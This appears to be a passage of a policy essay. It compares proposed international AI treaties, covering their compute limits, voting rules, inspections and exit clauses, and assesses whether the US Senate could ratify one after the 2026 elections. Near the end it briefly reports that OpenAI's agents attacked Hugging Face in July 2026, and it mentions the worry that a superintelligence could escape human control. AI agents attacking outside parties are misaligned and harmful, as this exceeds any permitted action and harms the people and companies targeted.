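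Governments could accept these controls in stages. Scher and colleagues describe one possible path, which starts with a joint declaration and limited information sharing. Secure channels, yearly confidential disclosures and advance notice of large training runs would follow, and then the two governments would negotiate limits and jointly test ways to verify them. The US–China channel for AI incidents announced in September 2026 resembles part of this path. Much of the early work could rest on political commitments, so legislatures might not have to vote until the two governments had some evidence that verification worked.

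### The same limits without a veto

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI argued for a worldwide ban in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The treaty text published with it, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, has the same limits on computation and clusters but a very different governance structure. It would create an International Superintelligence Agency with a conference in which every party has one vote. A 15-member Executive Council would make most decisions by majority. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council would have seats, and the conference would elect the other ten members.

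None of the five would have a veto. Eight members could order a challenge inspection of an American site even if the United States and China both voted against it. Six votes could be enough to change a compute threshold, because ten members make a quorum and the rule requires only a majority of those present and voting. The United States would have one of 15 votes, a smaller share than the 3 of 14 that France would have had in the EDC's Council.

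Formal amendments are much harder to make. Under the book's treaty, every party must accept an amendment, although 90 days of silence counts as acceptance if the Executive Council has recommended it. Luxembourg could therefore block a change to the treaty's purpose, even though the United States could not block a lower compute threshold. Scher and colleagues gave the Executive Council power over both kinds of change. They explain that any workable agreement needs both leading countries, and that requiring fewer states to consent makes the agreement easier to revise.

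The book's treaty also bans more research, covering any improvement in the methods for creating leading models and research into kinds of AI other than machine learning. The MIRI draft restricts only research that would materially advance progress towards superintelligence or undermine verification, and it explicitly permits work on specific applications. Under the book's treaty, inspectors might monitor AI researchers' whereabouts as well as their jobs, while the MIRI draft mentions only their employment.

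The book's treaty could be easier for companies to accept in some ways. A company could start training if the agency did not answer its request within 30 days, though the agency could extend that deadline. The agency would also keep information about lawful training runs confidential. Under the MIRI draft, the technical body would pass everything it learned to the US and Chinese governments, so an American company's training code could end up with a Chinese government agency.

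### A pause that depends on test results

In *International Agreements on AI Safety*, Rebecca Scholefield, Samuel Martin and Otto Barten propose a treaty with a compute threshold above which government AI safety institutes would test each model during its development. The treaty would not ban any model in advance, but if the institutes judged that a model posed an unacceptable risk, the state concerned would have to make sure that its developer paused. The treaty would ideally cover military models too, and it would need to include both the United States and China.

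Private auditors could check a developer's security and management, while public bodies would examine the model itself, with access to at least some of its inner workings. Companies that rent out computing power would have to identify their customers and report how much those customers used. States would enforce the rules at home, though the three researchers think inspections by an international body might reduce suspicion.

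The institutes would also set the threshold. In the other proposals the three researchers review, it ranges from 10^21 to 10^25 operations, a ten-thousandfold difference. A low threshold would bring many universities and small companies under the treaty, while a high one would affect only the largest developers.

The treaty's effect would depend even more on who has to prove what. The forecaster and AI researcher Luca Righetti assumes that governments will need to show that a model is dangerous, and recommends tests designed to convince sceptics, such as a controlled trial of whether a model helps amateurs make a biological weapon. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil want developers to prove that a model is safe. The conditional treaty is closer to the second view, because the institutes would have to be convinced that the risk is acceptable. But the UK's institute has said that its evaluations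 cannot certify a system as safe. If institutes demanded strong proof, they might have to pause nearly every large model, and if they accepted weak proof, the treaty might never stop anything. Legislators would have to vote without knowing which standard of proof the institutes would apply.

It is also unclear whose judgement would count. The researchers' summary of their proposal gives an international network of institutes the authority to pause development, but does not specify how the network would vote. For security reasons, an institute may be able to examine only its own country's models closely, in which case the others would have to accept its results. The treaty would be supranational if foreign institutes could overrule the American institute on American models, and intergovernmental if they could not. The recommendations also contain no rule on leaving the treaty.

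### A joint project with an American majority

Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* describes a different approach to control, in which a group of mostly democratic countries would build the most powerful AI together. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can. Forethought, a research organisation, presents the plan as unfinished work that it does not intend to pursue. The plan is modelled on Intelsat, which governments founded in 1964 to run communications satellites and whose members' votes depended on their investment.

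The nine founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Other countries, including China, could buy in later. Members would need the project's approval to train any model with more than 10^27 operations, a thousand times the limit in the MIRI draft. They would also have to accept checks to confirm that such a model could not do much of the work of AI research, though the plan does not specify who would carry them out.

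The United States would hold 52 per cent of the shares, and the other eight founders would together hold 15 per cent. Another 10 per cent would go to countries in good standing, and the remaining 23 per cent would be for sale to other investors. Votes would be proportional to shares, with ordinary decisions requiring a majority and major ones two-thirds.

| Votes in favour | Share | Ordinary decision | Major decision |
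|---|---|---|---|
| United States alone | 52% | Passes | Fails |
| Everyone except the United States | 48% | Fails | Fails |
| United States and the eight other founders | 67% | Passes | Passes |

The United States could therefore make ordinary decisions alone and block every major one. Major decisions include choosing the company that builds the AI, releasing a model and amending the treaty. The list does not include changing the compute threshold or approving a member's own training run. If these count as ordinary decisions, the United States could permit an American run outside the project and refuse a British one, even though the same restriction would formally apply to all members.

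The United States might even get control of major decisions. Companies can buy some of the 23 per cent but receive no votes. If they bought 22 points, only 78 points of voting shares would remain, and the American 52 would be exactly the two-thirds that major decisions require. The 10 per cent for countries in good standing may also carry no votes, since Forethought lists influence over decisions as a benefit of membership. Companies would then need to buy only 12 points for the United States to reach two-thirds.

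Forethought's outline of the plan avoids this by also requiring the agreement of two-thirds of the founders, or six of the nine. Four founders could then block a major decision even if the United States supported it. But the draft treaty in the appendix omits both this requirement and another safeguard, kill switches that would let the leaders of every founding member shut down the project's data centres. Forethought suspects that the United States might not accept the kill switches, and suggests letting each founder destroy only its own chips instead.

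The draft has no exit clause. Under the Vienna Convention, a state can leave such a treaty only if the other parties consent, the parties intended to allow withdrawal, or the nature of the treaty implies a right to withdraw. In the last two cases, the state must give at least twelve months' notice. The founders would have to agree on permanent arrangements within five years of developing AGI or by 2045, whichever came first.

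### Four institutions on a nuclear model

A government could also approve control in smaller pieces. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024; released publicly in July 2025) describes four institutions that could support one another.

| Institution | What it would do |
|---|---|
| Domestic regulation | Require risk assessments, and eventually permission, before the largest training runs |
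| International AI Agency | Check that national rules meet a common standard, and share the benefits of AI |
| Secure Chips Agreement | Deny advanced chips to countries whose rules the agency has not certified |
| US-led partnership | Train the largest models in a joint project of allied governments and companies |

Domestic regulation would need only national laws. An agency that checked national regulators could be less intrusive than one that approved each training run, at least initially, though Belfield expects it to try out data centre inspections later. The third institution provides the penalty, which is loss of access to AI chips. Many steps in making these chips depend on one to three companies worldwide, whereas each item on the control list for nuclear exports has at least six manufacturers. A country that lost access to chips would therefore struggle to find another supplier.

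That penalty would be hard to use against the United States. American companies design most AI chips, and the agreement would build on existing export controls, which Washington leads. The Non-Proliferation Treaty is similarly lopsided, but Belfield's domestic rules and the agency's checks would apply to the leading AI countries too.

Voting and withdrawal rules would matter as much here as in the other proposals. If the two institutions closely followed their nuclear precedents, no state would have a veto on the agency's board, and a state could leave the chips agreement on three months' notice. Belfield's plan assumes that leading AI models will continue to need ever more computation. He accepts that the case for the plan would be much weaker if better algorithms, or training spread over many sites, made huge data centres unnecessary.

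### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe, a 46-state organisation separate from the European Union, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law for signature in September 2024. The convention is legally binding, but its duties are broad. Parties must make sure that the use of AI is consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They must also assess risks, give people ways to complain about harmful decisions, and consider whether some uses need a moratorium or a ban.

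The convention lets each state decide how to meet most of its obligations. It covers public authorities directly, but a state can choose whether to apply the same obligations to private companies or deal with their risks by "other appropriate measures". The convention sets no limit on training and creates no international inspectors. Parties report to a conference of the parties, and each has its own domestic oversight body.

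The convention's exemptions cover most of what a security treaty would regulate. A party need not apply the convention to activities that protect its national security, though these must still respect international law. The convention does not cover national defence. It also exempts research on systems that are not yet in use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. These exemptions apply to every party, so the United States would get no special treatment. Its military and intelligence agencies would keep their current freedom of action.

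Amendments to the convention need every party's acceptance, so a majority cannot impose a change on any party. A state can leave on a little over three months' notice. Scholefield, Martin and Barten mention the convention among recent initiatives that many researchers consider insufficient. It is surely insufficient for controlling dangerous models, though its drafters had a different purpose.

Ten parties signed the convention on the first day, including the United States, Britain, Israel and the European Union. Canada, Japan, Switzerland and others followed in 2025, but China has not joined. The convention takes effect about three months after five signatories have ratified it, including at least three Council of Europe members. By September 2025, a year after the first signatures, nobody had ratified it, so it was not in force. The Council of Europe's treaty office publishes the current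 number of ratifications.

The MIRI draft, the book's treaty and Forethought's treaty contain no rule on how many ratifications they need. If negotiators did not add one, the Vienna Convention's default would apply, so the legislature of any one negotiating state could keep the treaty from taking effect.

| Proposal | Main rule | Who inspects | How it decides | Can the United States block decisions? | How a state leaves | Is the United States bound like the others? |
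|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | No training above 10^24 operations, limits on research | Technical body, American and Chinese inspectors | US–China consensus | Yes, but China can refuse training permits | 12 months' notice, giving up large chip clusters | By the limits, yes, but it shares control with China |
| If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies | Same training limits, broader research ban | International agency | Mostly by majority of 15 members | Only amendments | As above | Yes, apart from its permanent seat |
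| *International Agreements on AI Safety* | Pause if tests show unacceptable risk | Safety institutes, perhaps an international body | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | Yes |
| Forethought | Approval needed above 10^27 operations | Not specified | Weighted votes | Yes | No exit clause | On paper, but it may be able to approve its own training |
| Council of Europe convention | Broad human rights duties | Each state's own bodies | Amendments need every party | Yes, amendments, if it ratifies | About three months' notice | Yes, with security and defence exempt for all |

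## Whether an AI treaty could be ratified

Democrats won nine Republican seats in the US Senate in November 2026 and will hold a 56–44 majority from January, according to the Associated Press's *Democrats flipped 9 US Senate seats* (2026). An AI treaty would still need Republican votes and a President willing to negotiate it.

### Counting to 67

| Route through the Senate | Votes | Republicans needed if all 56 Democrats agree | Democrats needed if all 44 Republicans agree |
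|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty | 67 | 11 | 23 |
| Joint resolution, if opponents prolong the debate | 60 | 4 | 16 |
| Joint resolution, if they don't | 51 | 0 | 7 |

The 56 are the whole Democratic caucus (Altimari and Lesniewski, 2026, *Mary Peltola unseats Republican Sen. Dan Sullivan in Alaska*), including independents such as Bernie Sanders. If every senator votes, Republicans alone can block a treaty with ten votes to spare.

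A joint resolution must also pass the House, which the Democrats won too, and get the President's signature. Donald Trump promised on election night to veto Democratic legislation, according to CityNews' *Democrats win U.S. Senate, ending Republican dominance by harnessing voters' frustration* (2026). He would be unlikely to veto approval of an agreement he had made himself, but Congress can't make one for him. The Democrats will control the Senate's schedule and chair the Foreign Relations Committee, where treaties have tended to wait longer under more conservative chairmen, but this only helps once a President has sent the Senate a treaty.

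CityNews attributes the election result to high prices, the war in Iran and worries about corruption, so the new senators have no obvious mandate on AI.

### What Democrats have asked for

On 23 September, the day before Trump met Xi Jinping in Washington, seventeen Democratic senators asked him to negotiate a formal agreement on how companies develop, test and use the most advanced AI models. They wanted "technological verification" of whatever the two governments agreed to, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell & Colleagues Push Trump To Negotiate AI Guardrails With Xi Jinping*. IANS's *US senators seek AI safety pact with China* (2026) reports that the letter also asked Trump to consider a mutual pause in development. Asking for talks doesn't commit a senator to supporting the result, and even if all seventeen voted for a pause, its supporters would need 50 more votes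 to reach two-thirds of the Senate.

The Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer, was meanwhile pressing Trump to restrict China's access to American AI chips and chipmaking equipment. Tighter chip controls are an obvious concession to offer senators who distrust Beijing, but they would target China, whose signature the treaty needs. Obama's spending promises for New START did not have that drawback.

Senator Bernie Sanders urged Trump to seek a "comprehensive" AI treaty with China, citing the arms talks between Reagan and Gorbachev, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders Urges 'Great Deal Maker' Trump to Forge 'Comprehensive' AI Treaty* (2026). He and Representative Greg Casar then introduced a bill to ban artificial superintelligence permanently. The House version would also pause work on any system trained with at least 10^25 operations until a new federal department had its staff and rules in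 place, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, adds that the United States would pursue international agreements and use export controls to prevent superintelligence anywhere in the world.

The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reports that the bill had long odds in the outgoing Congress. It lapses when that Congress ends. Yassamin Ansari, an Arizona Democrat and an original House sponsor, wants a pause and a ban at the top of the party's agenda on "day 1". If Trump vetoed the bill, an override would need two-thirds of both houses, so the bill would be as hard to pass in the Senate as a treaty.

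If it did become law, though, a treaty with similar limits would require much less change from the United States, since American companies would already have stopped. Congress had similarly decided to destroy US chemical weapons long before the Senate voted on the international ban. But a country that has already stopped has less to offer in the negotiation.

### What Trump might sign

Trump's remarks on AI regulation seem inconsistent. In September he posted that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART" President (Boak, *Trump dismisses new AI guardrails, says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'*, 2026). In November he told CBS "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they didn't leave the United States well behind China, and he was open to working with Democrats on them (*Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails*, 2026). Ten days later he told Asian and Pacific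 leaders in Shenzhen that "we oppose any form of globalist regulation" (Hürriyet Daily News, *'US opposes globalist regulation of AI'*, 2026). After the summit he said that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", and then announced "joint guardrails" (Frudd, *Bessent*, 2026).

These statements are consistent if "globalist" means an international body with powers of its own. Trump might then accept a bargain between two presidents but not an agency that licenses American companies. This is a guess, since he often changes his wording, but it fits his domestic policy. One of his executive orders rules out mandatory licensing before companies release new models, and requiring permission to train a model would go further.

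If Trump did sign a treaty, he could probably get it through the Senate more easily than a Democrat could. As Kreps and colleagues argue, wavering senators find a hawk's signature more reassuring. Trump has told reporters that "whoever wins SI wins", using his preferred term for AI, so it would be strange for him to sign a treaty that let China win. The same belief makes him unlikely to sign one that slows American companies. A hawk's signature is also less reassuring if senators think the President wants a deal for its own sake.

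### Beijing

In a mid-September essay, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, called for slower AI development. China's Foreign Ministry responded that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt global AI governance, and the state-backed Global Times called his proposal a "Cold War playbook", according to NDTV Profit's *China Differs On Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call*. Their criticism had some basis, because the essay also asked Washington not to sell powerful AI chips or chipmaking equipment to China, according to Stan (2026) in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*. Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, wrote that weekend that AI had become a new arena of strategic rivalry between great powers, according to The Insider, a Russian news site summarising Washington Post reporting.

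Beijing has rejected a slowdown that comes with a chip blockade, but it hasn't rejected safety agreements in general. Xi said in November that the two countries should coordinate against AI risks. Nobody has publicly offered China a slowdown with easier access to chips, so its response is unknown. Schumer's position suggests how the Senate would receive such an offer.

In China, the Standing Committee is very unlikely to refuse to ratify a treaty that the leadership has signed, and it can change most of the laws the treaty affects. But the leaders must agree among themselves before signing, and ministers like Chen would presumably have a say. China could also delay ratification after signing, as it has with the nuclear test ban, and it might well wait for the US Senate to vote first.

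China's ratification procedure may make the American vote harder to win. A Chinese negotiator can't plausibly claim that the legislature would reject further concessions, so American senators may feel that their side should have pushed for more. They also know that no opposition party or free press in China would expose a violation. Their natural response is to demand more inspection, which would apply to American data centres too.

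### The companies and the public

Sam Altman of OpenAI supported Amodei's call and wrote that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness". He also said that the industry would need the government's help with international coordination. Elon Musk backed the call for caution too. A company that would slow down if its competitors did has an interest in a binding rule. The chemical industry's support greatly helped the chemical weapons treaty in the Senate.

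But the chemical companies accepted inspections that left their business running. An AI company could support a slower pace in general and still reject a particular treaty, especially one that forbids new models. Chipmakers would have even less to gain from such a treaty. According to a headline on NDTV Profit's site, shares in Micron, Intel, AMD and SanDisk fell by up to 7 per cent on the call for a slowdown, which suggests who would lobby senators against a treaty. Some employees of AI companies would go further than their employers. A safety researcher at OpenAI and an engineer at Google DeepMind endorsed the Sanders bill, though the engineer said he was speaking for himself.

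Most Americans say in polls that they would accept slower AI development. In spring 2025 Gallup surveyed 3,128 adults for the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank on technology and national security. Eighty per cent wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if this slowed AI development, and 9 per cent preferred faster development with fewer rules. That autumn the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI, polled 2,000 adults. Sixty-four per cent said that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it.

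The second sponsor had a stake in the answer, but the first had no obvious reason to want that result, and the two polls point the same way. Both predate the incidents of 2026, and neither measured how people would feel about Chinese inspectors in Texas. Public opinion may not matter much if voters aren't paying attention, as most weren't when the Senate approved New START.

### Three designs in the Senate

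| | Halt with inspectors | US-led joint project | Incident notice and testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority that leaves Washington | Control over large training runs | Little, since the United States has 52 per cent of the shares | None, if each government tests its own models |
| Is the United States bound? | Yes, heavily | On paper | Yes, lightly |
| Likely opponents | AI and chip companies, the armed forces | Companies left out, allied parliaments | Intelligence agencies, companies with secrets |
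| Possible side payments | Compensation for owners, other defence spending | Contracts and shares | Protection of trade secrets, money for testing |
| If the Senate refuses | The race goes on, with the United States ahead for now | American companies carry on alone | The existing channel continues |

The AI halt treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues at MIRI would let a Chinese inspector refuse an American company permission to train a model. That alone might lead the present Senate to reject it. The treaty would also face opposition from people with jobs and budgets to protect. On 30 September Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the military's use of AI and drones. Supporters of the Geneva Protocol found in 1926 that a young service with a budget to defend can be a formidable opponent.

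Compensation would be expensive. Obama's promises to win support for New START came to about $85 billion, and Trump has said he would reject AI rules that "destroy trillions of dollars of value". Exempting military models would cost less and would probably win votes, as it did for Euratom in France. But China would take the same exemption, and the two most capable militaries could then keep building what the treaty was meant to stop.

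Senators' votes on an AI treaty would depend most on what they expect to happen if the Senate rejects it. Those who think the United States is winning the AI race see little harm in voting no, while those who think nobody will be able to control the winner's system see a great deal. So far, only a small part of the Senate has publicly leaned towards the second view.

Forethought's plan for a joint project requires a much smaller concession from senators, because the United States would hold most of the votes. Contracts and data centres can go to the states of wavering senators, much as the uranium plant at Oak Ridge went to Tennessee. Senators would probably demand an exit clause, which the draft lacks, and some would ask why the country should share a lead it already has.

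Ratification might be harder abroad. Parliaments in Germany, Japan and elsewhere would have to approve limits on their own companies under an American majority. The Non-Proliferation Treaty was a similarly unequal bargain, and West Germany and Japan took about six years to ratify it. This time their alternative may be complete dependence on American companies, which could make a small share in the project look attractive. But China would start outside the project, so ratification would not slow the main rival and might well speed it up.

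**Notice and testing.** Nobody has published a full draft of this treaty, but it would probably require each government to warn the other of serious AI incidents, test its own companies' most capable models before release, and share some of the results. This is close to what the seventeen senators asked for and to existing American practice. Trump signed an order in June that created a voluntary process for developers to share models with the government before release, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*.

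The intelligence agencies might object that incident reports would reveal to Beijing which American systems are vulnerable. Companies would worry about leaks, but the Senate could reassure them with the kind of trade-secret protection it demanded for chemical plants. It looks as if both objections can be overcome. A treaty like this could probably get 67 votes if a President wanted it ratified, because it transfers no authority and limits no weapons.

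However, the President may not ask the Senate to approve a treaty. He can agree on incident notices by executive agreement, or continue with the political commitments of 2026, and save the Senate's time for something else. He would mainly lose enforcement. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor the Trump–Xi understanding on military AI. Congress would still have to pass a law to make companies report incidents, and a hostile amendment to that law could do as much damage as the refusal clause of 1998 did to chemical inspections.

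### Steel or soldiers

The French Assembly put France's coal and steel companies under a supranational authority, but in 1954 it refused to do the same with the army. The relevance of the 1954 vote to an AI treaty depends on whether US senators see AI companies as an industry or as part of the country's defences. An AI treaty would restrain companies more than soldiers, so the coal and steel vote may be the better precedent. That vote is fairly encouraging, but the 62 per cent it won would fall short of the two-thirds required in the US Senate.

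That precedent has a second difficulty. West Germany had the stronger coal and steel industry, and France gained some control over it. West Germany accepted the authority while under occupation, as a way of regaining equal standing. In AI, the United States would be in West Germany's position, but it has no comparable reason to accept such an authority.

American leaders also tend to talk about AI as the French talked about their army. Scott Bessent, the Treasury Secretary, told CNBC that "we must stay ahead", and that American laboratories at the frontier were the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties* (McBride and Thierer, 2025), published by Lawfare, makes the argument at greater length. It describes technological dominance as a key part of national security and concludes that dialogue is wise but binding limits would be foolish.

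Sceptics of an AI treaty argue mainly that it would be hard to verify. Nuclear weapons need scarce and bulky components, they say, while checking an AI system would probably require deep access to models, data and code that no company or government wants to hand over. Supporters reply that advanced chips are scarce too, and that inspectors can count them. That is a good answer as long as dangerous models need huge data centres. But counting chips doesn't reveal what they are used for, and more efficient training would let a cheat use fewer of them. The verification objection is weaker against a treaty on incidents, because the victim of an attack often finds out about it without an inspector.

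McBride and Thierer also say that agreements "will never bind illiberal nations", so rivals would catch up while the United States held back. They cite China's refusal to sign even a non-binding text on military AI. "Never" is too strong, since China later affirmed human control over nuclear weapons and the Soviet Union largely kept to the missile limits it signed. The worry about catching up is harder to dismiss, because if China broke a halt, the United States could resume training, but perhaps only after it had given up many of its chips. China has the opposite worry, that limits agreed now would make the American lead permanent. The Soviet government made much the same complaint about the Baruch Plan in 1946.

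Andrea Miotti, who founded the campaign group ControlAI, thinks a focus on this rivalry misses the main danger. In his view, a superintelligence that escaped human control would threaten every country, including the one that built it, so no state could win by cheating. If he is right, the comparison with 1954 is a poor one, because a danger common to all states would not divide legislators as fear of other countries did then. The treaty that reassured some French deputies about the Soviet Union alarmed others about Germany.

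Warnings about AI can win votes for a treaty only if legislators and governments believe them. Trump calls the technology "almost completely good", and the Chinese government regards the warnings as fearmongering. Fear of nuclear war was also widespread in 1946, but it took more than twenty years and the Cuban missile crisis before the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their missiles.

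A severe incident could speed up ratification. Governments adopted a convention on early notification of nuclear accidents five months after the Chernobyl disaster of April 1986, and the United States ratified it two years later. The convention provided for warnings but did not limit reactors, and it let each state decide whether to report weapons accidents. It is therefore a hopeful precedent for a narrow AI treaty but a weak one for a halt. The AI incidents of 2026 have had a smaller effect. OpenAI's agents attacked the company Hugging Face in July, but the dialogue and the White House Accord that followed in September did not need a vote.

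Ratification would also depend a good deal on whose model caused the incident. McBride and Thierer wrote eighteen months before the Hugging Face attack, and a worse attack by an American system might persuade some senators who now agree with them to support a treaty. If the model were Chinese, Bessent's argument that American laboratories are the best defence would probably gain votes, and a treaty's supporters might be no more able to win ratification than Carter was after the invasion of Afghanistan.
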